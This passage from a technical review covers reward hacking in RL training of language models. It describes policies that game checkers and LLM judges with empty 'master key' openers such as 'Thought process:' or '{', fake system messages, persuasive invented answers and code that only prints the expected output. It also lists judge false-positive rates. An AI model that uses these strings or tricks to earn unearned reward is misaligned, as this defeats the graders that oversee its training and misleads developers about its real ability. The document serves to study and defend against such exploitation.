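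The sharp drop at 40% fits the formula. FPR and FNR are both 0.4, so only a fifth of the original signal remains, and the policy would need much longer to learn from it. At 50%, the tests should provide no signal. The policy still improved on its starting score of 0.487, probably because the penalty for a missing code block was never flipped.

Flipping a whole group is also mild noise for GRPO. It reverses every advantage in the group but cannot create a difference in rewards where there was none. If all 16 programs fail every test, a flip makes them all pass, and the group still has no effect. When Plesner and colleagues flipped each completion separately with a 10% chance, such a group could contain a few false successes that training would reinforce. The best score at that noise level was 0.864, against 0.891 for group flips in the corresponding comparison. The size of this gap is uncertain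 because there were only two runs with individual flips, but checkers in real use are more likely to misjudge single answers than to invert whole groups.

The same study includes a test that is close to CodeZero. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass the unit tests, rather than running them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871. With Qwen3-4B, which is from the same family and of the same size as the evaluator named in CodeZero's documentation, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This judge accepted over 90% of the programs that passed the tests, so the more likely cause is the failing code it also accepted. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and do not claim to have isolated the cause. The result is still worrying for a network whose rewards may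 come from a model of that size.

### Errors that a policy can seek out

The formula assumes that the checker has the same FPR and FNR for both policies. That is reasonable for random errors, but a checker that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer has a higher FPR for a policy that writes such answers more often.

The policy in the earlier example has a true accuracy of 30% and an observed reward of 29%. Another policy is right 10% of the time, but half of its wrong answers contain a phrase that the checker always accepts. Its FPR is therefore 50%, and with the same FNR of 15%, its observed reward is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53.5%. The less accurate policy receives almost twice the reward, even though FPR and FNR add up to less than 1 for each policy.

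In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers from Reasoning Gym and tracked both reward and true accuracy. Random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. The same happened when the checker always rejected correct answers in a common format, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

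Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct number, it was soon accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers. By about step 50, almost all completions earned the full reward, so there was little difference in reward to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below what training with a perfect checker achieved. In another run, the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and mostly kept its arithmetic correct, but its accuracy also levelled off below that of training with a perfect checker.

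The word "python" was far more harmful. The policy began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of working through the sum, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that complete collapse was possible even when the FPR started very low.

In these experiments, consistent false negatives only caused a delay, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the gap between the rule alone and the rule with the untuned judge did not close with more training. The two kinds of rejection differ because a policy can stop using a format that the checker always rejects, but it has no general way to avoid a rejection over units when a geometry question doesn't show whether the reference answer is in degrees or radians.

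Averaging the scores of several nodes would cancel out many independent random mistakes, but not an error that all their evaluators share.

### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

A unit test reliably checks a program on the inputs it contains but provides no information about other inputs. It can be a single line, such as `assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3`, which fails if the function returns anything but 3. The faulty program from the CodeZero section fails this test but passes tests on lists whose highest number appears only once. With only two tests of the second kind, it would earn the full reward of 1. Adding the test it fails would cut the reward to 0 under an all-or-nothing rule, or to two thirds if the reward is the share of tests passed.

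Gaps like this are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined the tests in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two sets of software-repair tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that this audit found tests that accepted at least one wrong solution in 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined.

Zhang then measured how such gaps affect training. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version called MBPP+ has about 105. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, one with the original tests as the reward and one with the extra tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds. During training, the policy scored 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but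 failed the extra ones, and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. Many of the others failed because of peculiarities in the test suites.

The weak tests still did little measurable harm. On new problems, the model trained with more tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was near its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow. Two other small models gave similar results.

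This seems to contradict the collapse over "python", since a weak test also accepts the same wrong program every time. The likely reason for the difference is that the tests' mistakes on different problems have little in common. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a program that mishandles repeated numbers passes only where the tests for that problem leave out repeats. In the largest category of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. A policy rewarded for one of them learns little that helps it cheat on another problem. Zhang limits the finding to small models and short runs, and larger models might find more general patterns.

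Zhang also found a way to find the weak tests with little compute. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count predicted well which problems would produce wrong rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Testing the checker before training

Some checkers have more general bugs, which developers can look for without training a model. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing, which means giving a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray wrote pairs of checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands to other software. In each pair, one checker contained typical programming mistakes and the other was strict.

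The faulty mathematics checker accepted the first number anywhere in a response, so "12 is too small. Final answer: 15" could earn a reward when the reference answer was 12. It accepted 83% of the wrong answers in the test. The faulty code checker accepted programs that just printed the expected text, and it accepted 56% of the wrong programs. The faulty command checker looked for the required fields but ignored their values, and it accepted 87% of the wrong commands. The strict versions accepted none of these wrong answers.

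Ray then added the stricter rules one at a time. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positives from 100 out of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. For code, requiring the function to return the right value instead of printing it cut them from 55 out of 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests brought them to zero.

Ray also tested Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker from the comparison by Huang and colleagues. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten gave the correct value in ordinary text but didn't mark it as the final answer, so they broke Ray's format rule more than they got the mathematics wrong. Math-Verify's near-perfect record on ordinary model answers still doesn't show how it handles inputs designed to confuse it.

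To test whether a learner would find the bugs during training, Ray used a very simple one that chose among ready-made responses and adjusted its choices based on the reward. When trained with the faulty mathematics checker, it earned an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. When trained with the strict checker, both figures were 91%. This shows that the bugs are easy to exploit once a learner has suitable responses to choose from. Ray did not train a language model, which would first have to produce such responses itself.

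### When hacking takes over in coding tasks

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when exploitation becomes dominant in language models. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights on LeetCode programming problems, in an environment with known loopholes, and recorded 325 runs. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the completions exploited a loophole.

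A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of completions per prompt all changed the timing, with more completions bringing the onset forward. Chance also affected it, since repeated runs with identical settings had different onsets. Going from easy problems to hard ones also made hacking worse.

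Deng and colleagues used ten runs of the smaller model to fit a simulator that tracks how often the policy solves each problem, hacks it or does something else. In the simulator, a reward on one problem can change behaviour on others, which is how a reusable trick spreads. For eight new training set-ups with the larger model, the simulator's predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, and the policy then trained almost twice as long before hacking took over.

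The true success rate does not always fall when a model starts hacking its reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment that records true success separately from the reward, true success fell for some models when they began to cheat and levelled off for others. Levelling off is easy to miss when only the rising reward is visible.

Deng and colleagues trained each policy on its own completions. On a network like RL Swarm, a policy could also learn a trick from another node's completions that it would rarely or never have written itself, so sharing completions could make the onset earlier for every policy.

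## Empty answers that LLM judges mark as correct

Larger judges can also accept empty answers. The policy that learned to earn reward with a lone "{" was trained against a judge with 1.5 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues used a judge with 72 billion weights, and their policy still found an equally empty answer that the judge accepted.

### A policy that stopped answering

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with REINFORCE, an older method than GRPO that also makes the tokens of well-rewarded completions more likely. Training used 30,000 web-derived questions from WebInstructSub, with four completions per question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each completion with a reference answer, and the completion earned the reward if the judge answered YES.

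During training, the completions shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. KL divergence measures how far a policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Zhao and colleagues plot both curves but not the reward. The reward was presumably high by the end, because the judge accepted about 90% of the finished policy's answers to 5,000 other questions. Of those answers, 94.26% consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". Another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and nearly all the rest were variations on that sentence.

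The advantage formula shows how this can happen under GRPO too. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct answers, four wrong ones and one bare opener, and the judge accepts the opener. The opener gets an advantage of 1, the same as each correct answer. Later, the group might contain seven accepted openers and one real attempt at the problem. If the attempt is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. If it is right, all eight completions earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. As long as the judge accepts the openers, an attempt to solve the problem can't earn more reward than an opener.

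Even when the reward looks good, a node's owner can detect the collapse from the length of the completions, without knowing the correct answers.

### Ten strings and ten judges

Zhao and colleagues call a string a "master key" if it has no useful content but judges accept it as the answer to many different questions. The ten they tested were a blank space, three single punctuation marks, and six openers, including "Thought process:", "Solution", and translations of "Solution" into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

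The researchers submitted each of the ten strings as the whole response to 18,252 questions from five test sets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning also cover other fields. None of the strings answers any question, so every YES is a false positive and the responses don't need labelling. The standard prompt included an instruction to return NO if a solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous", so the judge should have rejected all ten.

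| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one string on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Other researchers had trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers. The rest are general-purpose models, tested in versions from 2025 or earlier, so the rates apply to judges of that time.

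A judge can have a low average false positive rate across empty answers and still accept one of them very often. General-Verifier accepted "Solution" on 0.1% of AIME problems but "Thought process:" on 87%. A policy needs only one such answer to exploit the judge, though a high false positive rate alone does not determine which one it will learn.

Openers usually fooled the commercial OpenAI models more often than punctuation did. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect hacking. If their policy had learned this opener instead of "{", GPT-4o might have missed much of the hacking.

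Tests on ordinary answers did not reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues had five people check 500 answers from a small model, then compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdicts of the five. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88, even though it accepted two thirds of the empty answers in the other test.

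### Larger judges and different prompts

In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its kappa was only 0.10, which made it useless as a judge. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mid-sized judges, but this pattern comes from one family, and both LLaMA3 models did badly.

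They also tried two changes to the prompt. One left out the question, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. The other asked the judge to reason step by step, and they took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table gives the average FPR over the ten strings.

| Judge and test set | Standard prompt | Without the question | Reasoning and five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | | | |
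| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the prompt for mathematics because doing so helped so much. In other fields, a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. The exact wording of the prompt may also matter. Lyu and colleagues used a different prompt that also left out the question, and found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of their mathematics problems, compared with 12.1% on MATH in the earlier test.

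Taking five votes from the same model did not reliably help. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so its results don't isolate the effect of voting. But all five votes can contain the same mistake, as can the scores from nodes that run copies of one judge.

### Why a judge might accept "Solution"

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves, match their own answer to the reference, and return YES without properly comparing the reference with the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, but rarely saw it in other models. This behaviour would explain why removing the question helps, since a judge cannot solve a problem it has not been given.

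The results with step-by-step reasoning also fit. Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its false positive rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K, where the problems are easy enough for it to solve, but barely changed it on AIME, where the problems are much harder. With the same prompt, LLaMA3-8B accepted 77.9% of the empty answers on GSM8K and only 5% to 11% on AIME, depending on the string.

In other cases, the judge may simply lean towards YES when nothing in the response contradicts the reference. Under the standard prompt, LLaMA3-8B accepted 82% of the empty answers on AIME, though a model of that size probably could not solve most of those problems. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning when it was given no question to solve.

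Zhao and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and leave the mechanism to later research. A more direct test would check whether a judge accepts empty answers mainly on problems it can solve, but they don't report one.

### Retraining the judge

Their fix started with an existing set of 160,000 questions, each with a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They selected 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences typically introduce the task without solving it, as in "we need to find the mode, median, and average." They labelled all of these sentences NO, added them to the original data, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. None of the ten master keys appeared among the added examples.

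The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and at most 2.9% for any string on any test set. Adding so many examples labelled NO could have made it reject correct answers too, but its agreement with other graders stayed high, with a kappa of 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for the human verdicts. A version with 32 billion weights did slightly worse, accepting 0.8% of the empty answers on average.

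Most of this improvement occurred even without the truncated solutions. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and trained on only the original 160,000 examples, without the extra 20,000, had an average FPR of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before any of this training. Part of that drop may come from the stricter prompt that both retrained judges used. The truncated solutions mattered mainly on NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM accepted 5.2% of the empty answers and Master-RM-7B accepted 0.7%. On the other four sets, Multi-sub RM already accepted at most 0.1%.

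But fine-tuning does not always make a judge safer, since the judge that rewarded "{" in Huang and colleagues' run was also fine-tuned.

### Newer judges and unfamiliar strings

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, retested the ten master keys on several open models. They counted a question as a failure if the judge marked any of the ten strings as correct, so their rates are higher than Zhao and colleagues' averages. By this measure, Qwen3-30B failed on 79% to 98% of questions, depending on the test set. The older Qwen2.5-7B failed less often on all four sets.

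The audit by Lyu and colleagues includes two models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a single symbol on 84.7%, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5%. A judge can therefore avoid this weakness, but developers cannot assume that a newer one does. Neither retest covers newer versions of the commercial models.

The collapse recurred when Li and colleagues trained policies with GRPO and used Qwen3-30B as the judge. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K, although the policies received no examples of strings that fool judges. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, add that the MATH collapses mostly ended in empty outputs, which became fixed within about 170 steps. After Li and colleagues retrained the judge on strings known to fool such models, none of the 20 corresponding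 runs collapsed. Master-RM has less evidence of this kind, since Gupta and Joshi list its repair as tested only offline.

Li and colleagues tested Master-RM on a much larger collection of unseen strings. At least one string worked on about 2% of AIME questions and 10% of MATH questions, whereas the ten master keys had never worked on either set. The strings came from attacks on other models, so these rates may understate what a policy could find by training against Master-RM itself. However, none of the strings worked when Li and colleagues attached them to a full but incorrect solution.

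Multi-sub RM did almost as well as Master-RM against the same collection, with 10.8% on MATH compared with 9.6%, and the gaps on the other sets were smaller. The truncated solutions therefore seem to have given little extra protection against unfamiliar strings. According to Gupta and Joshi, Li and colleagues' own retrained judges also had false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31% on newly found strings.

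A policy can also fool a judge with too much text. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper presenting a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which the policy put increasingly complex code into its answers until the judge began accepting wrong ones. Adding a check on answer style stopped this. A judge trained only to reject short, empty openers would have seen no examples of this behaviour.

People can also deliberately exploit LLM judges' susceptibility to irrelevant text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, lists planting instructions in an answer among the known attacks on these judges.

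A developer can block the ten master keys without a better judge. None of them contains a final answer, so a fixed rule that requires one in a box would reject all ten before the judge saw them. A policy could still satisfy that rule by boxing a guess, and the judge would then have to compare the guess with the reference answer.

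## Predicting which judge errors a model will learn to exploit

A frozen judge may accept many kinds of empty answer, but a policy usually learns to exploit one of them first. The judge's false-positive rates alone are not enough to predict which. For example, the untuned judge in Huang and colleagues' study often accepted "{", but the policy did not exploit that judge. A policy can earn reward from a kind of empty answer only if it sometimes writes that kind, so Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it, then used both rates to predict which kind the policy would exploit first.

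### Propensity and exposure

A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist mainly of that pattern. Its exposure is the number of rewards it would earn on average in one training step:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × FPR

Lyu and colleagues trained on 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 prompts. If the policy writes a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.61, or about 6.2 rewarded responses per step. If the policy writes another pattern 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 0.7. The first pattern therefore earns about nine times as many rewards at the start of training, although the second would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone because its FPR is higher.

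### Seeding patterns into a policy

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the patterns were 13 kinds of response from Huang and colleagues plus the openers from Zhao and colleagues. They include lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. On its own, the policy produced one of these patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 responses to the candidate problems, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given out about 0.03 such rewards per step.

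Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the doses, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A judge's FPR for a pattern stayed the same across the three versions, so a change in which pattern the policy exploited would point to propensity as a cause.

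They then trained these policies with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems with integer answers. Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, nine used three other judges to test whether the predictions carried over, and three were controls without seeded patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based gold checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. The researchers recorded the exposure of every pattern before each run.

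### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six of those 12 runs. In five of the 12, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

Lyu and colleagues also used AUROC to test how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest across the 24 core runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher on the measure than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

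| Measure taken before training | AUROC, 24 core runs | Ranked the first exploited pattern highest, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 |
| FPR alone | 0.937 | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | cannot rank patterns |

FPR alone has a high AUROC, probably because many of the comparisons involve patterns that the judge hardly ever accepts, which are easy to rule out. FPR is much less useful for choosing among the patterns that a judge does accept. For the last row, the researchers assumed that less accurate judges would be easier to exploit. The result below 0.5 means that this assumption was wrong more often than right. The least accurate core judge was the untuned one from Huang and colleagues' experiments. On hard problems, the policy exploited this judge in only one of three runs, but it exploited the more accurate fine-tuned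 copy in all three.

Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before the first exploited pattern took hold. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 runs gives about 43 steps at an exposure of 6.2 and about 410 at 0.7, which is longer than the runs lasted.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Using 1.92 as a threshold, the researchers correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges. However, the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

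### Masking a pattern and seeding only two

A developer who finds a flaw might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one pattern masked, so that it could no longer earn a reward. In two runs they masked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they masked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps.

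The researchers had recorded a prediction for each masked run. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of the four runs, while FPR alone did so in none. In the other run, exposure predicted a fake system message. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, only slightly more often than it accepted the starting policy's responses overall (26%).

In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs used only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure while the other had either a higher FPR or a higher propensity. Each cell below gives a pattern's propensity, FPR and exposure.

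| Judge | Exploited first | Other pattern | Step when exploitation began | Step when the other pattern took hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority: 2.13%, 61%, 3.33 | claimed explanation: 0.59%, 90%, 1.35 | 60 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority: 2.16%, 61%, 3.37 | claimed explanation: 0.39%, 90%, 0.89 | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.46%, 69%, 4.33 | "Thought process:": 0.66%, 86%, 1.46 | 40 | 50 |
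| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.58%, 69%, 4.55 | "Thought process:": 0.56%, 86%, 1.24 | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claimed explanation: 1.40%, 90%, 3.23 | fake system message: 1.87%, 30%, 1.43 | 60 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claimed explanation: 1.59%, 90%, 3.66 | fake system message: 2.02%, 30%, 1.55 | 50 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure appeared first all six times, within the range of steps that the researchers had predicted. But they trained only policies for which the patterns' exposures clearly differed, and discarded one planned pairing because the difference was too uncertain. The runs show that the product matters more than either factor alone, but not how well it predicts which pattern will appear first when the exposures are close.

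### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues ran each combination of core judge and starting policy on two sets of problems. The unmodified policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

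The judges were no stricter on the easy problems. They accepted 14.7% of the responses that fitted a pattern in both sets. What differed was how much each acceptance was worth. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

The advantage calculation uses the sample standard deviation, so the only accepted response in a group gets an advantage of 2.47. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems, which gives each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

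Hard problems also produce more groups in which every answer is wrong, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If the policy solves a problem one time in eight, about 34% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with almost none if it solves the problem three times in four. In a group with no correct answer, an accepted exploit is the only source of reward.

A pattern also loses advantage whenever the judge rejects it. Averaging over acceptances and rejections, its expected advantage is approximately

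√(7/8) × (FPR − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

The expected advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the group's responses overall. For a pattern with an FPR of 61%, it is about 0.92 when q is 21% and −0.06 when q is 64%. On easy problems, the policy would therefore do better on average by answering properly. The formula also explains the failed masking prediction, because the policy had little to gain from the fake system message, which had an FPR of 30%. Lyu and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993 by multiplying the propensity by the expected advantage instead of the FPR.

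The effect would remain without the division by the standard deviation, since an accepted response would still get about 0.8 on hard problems and less than 0.4 on easy ones. Difficulty may not explain the whole contrast, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two datasets, and the researchers did not repeat the training with problems from a single source.

### Later takeovers

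Exposure describes the policy before training and becomes out of date as the policy changes. In three of the two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. The same happened with "{" in one of the main runs.

Suppose the judge accepts the first pattern 61% of the time. Once nearly every response uses that pattern, the judge accepts about 61% of the responses in each group, so the pattern's expected advantage falls to about zero. Another pattern with an FPR of 90% now has an expected advantage of about 0.56 and can spread, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. In all six of the study's runs where another pattern later took over, the later pattern had the higher FPR. In the first run in the table, the pattern with the 90% FPR could not take over because it had disappeared from the policy's responses by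 the time the first pattern dominated.

A pattern with low starting exposure may therefore still become common, and a team that blocks only the pattern with the highest exposure may face another one later.

### Large differences between judges

The eight judges differed widely in the patterns they accepted. Seven were used in the training runs, and Lyu and colleagues tested the eighth without training against it. The table shows two of the patterns for six of the judges. Accuracy here is the average of the share of correct answers the judge accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, measured on the policy's own responses.

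| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% | 98.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% | not measured |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% | not measured |

xVerify accepted none of the 14 strings on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted both strings in the table most of the time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only "{". When "{" made up just 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, the researchers predicted that the policy would not exploit this judge, and it didn't. Qwen3.8-27B accepted so little that every exposure would have been below 0.17 even at the highest measured propensities, so the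 researchers did not train against it.

A network could choose a judge partly by these rates, but they apply only to these 14 strings, with particular prompts and settings, so a judge that rejects all of them may still accept something else.

### Exploitation without seeding

The policy exploited no judge in the three control runs, so all the evidence for exposure comes from behaviour that the researchers taught it. That evidence is also limited to one small model working on integer-answer mathematics. The researchers taught the policy the exact strings they had tested on the judges, but in an ordinary run a policy may write many variations on a pattern, and judges may accept these at different rates. This would make exposure harder to measure.

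Seeding may also change which trick a policy uses. In *Countdown-Code*, policies could cheat on number puzzles by altering either the problem or the test. A model that had seen cheating in about 1.2% of its fine-tuning examples learned during reinforcement learning to make the test always pass. Another model, without this fine-tuning, learned to change the target number to match a sum it could compute. Only two of the eight models tested without fine-tuning learned to cheat.

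Larger policies have exploited judges without seeding, as in the runs by Huang and Zhao and their colleagues. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that began after about 400 steps, a point the control runs did not reach. Su trained four models on each of four task mixtures, and in one of the 16 runs the model learned to exploit GPT-4o as a judge of factual answers. Its responses had headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. In a test of 150 questions, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the model's responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

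An audit limited to the 14 patterns would have missed this, because the responses were full answers in a persuasive format. Su also had GPT-4o reformat answers from models that had not learned the trick, and acceptance rates rose by 7 to 13 points. The problem did not recur after Su switched to a much shorter judging prompt, but it had occurred in only one of the original 16 runs, so this does not prove that the new prompt prevented it.

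Exposure is also harder to interpret when a pattern can appear alongside a real answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known preferences, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. Policies began to exploit these preferences between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and never did in the other two. Exploitation began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because ordinary learning also made the feature more common. Exposure measured at the start of training would not capture that increase.

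### What pooling completions might change

Lyu and colleagues trained each policy separately, so what follows is an inference from the exposure formula and not a result they tested.

Suppose eight nodes each train on 256 completions per step, scored by copies of one judge. One node's policy writes a pattern in 4% of its completions, the others never write it, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. Without sharing, the first node's exposure is about 6.2 accepted examples per step, and the other nodes have none. If each node instead draws its completions evenly from the whole network, the pattern appears in 0.5% of them, so every node's exposure is about 0.8. The first node's exposure falls, but the other seven policies, which never wrote the pattern, now train on rewarded examples of it.

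The way nodes choose completions could increase this exposure, for example if they discard groups with equal rewards, as in the controlled SAPO experiment. If no policy can solve a problem and the judge rejects every ordinary mistake, all completions get zero reward except those with an exploit the judge accepts, so only groups containing such an exploit would survive the filter.

Adding copies of the judge would not lower the false positive rate. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same exploitative responses five times, the acceptance rate varied by only about one percentage point.

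If the network used the pooled completions to put eight times as many responses in each step, exposure would be eight times higher. But each response would have about an eighth of the weight in an averaged update, so exploitation would not necessarily begin in fewer steps. The level of 1.92 comes from steps of 256 responses and should not serve as a safety limit for other batch sizes. The formula also does not show how strongly a policy would respond to text from another model that the policy itself would be very unlikely to write.

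### Auditing a judge before training

A training team could turn these measurements into an audit of the judge and the policy together:

1. **Fix the judge's set-up.** Use the same prompt, sampling settings and method of extracting answers in the audit as in training.
2. **Collect patterns to test.** Start with published strings, then look for others by fuzzing the judge, as Ray did with rule-based checkers. Include full wrong answers in persuasive formats as well as empty ones.
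3. **Measure the FPR of each pattern.** Submit it to the judge on several hundred problems from the planned training set. Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems.
4. **Measure its propensity.** Sample the exact starting policy on the training problems. On a network of different models, this means sampling every model that will contribute completions, and repeating the test when a new one joins.
5. **Rank the patterns by exposure.** Also compare each FPR with the share of all the policy's responses that the judge accepts, especially on hard problems. A pattern with an FPR well above that share has the most to gain.
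6. **Block the leading patterns and test again.** Check that the new rule does not reject correct answers, then recalculate the ranking, because exploitation may move to the next pattern.
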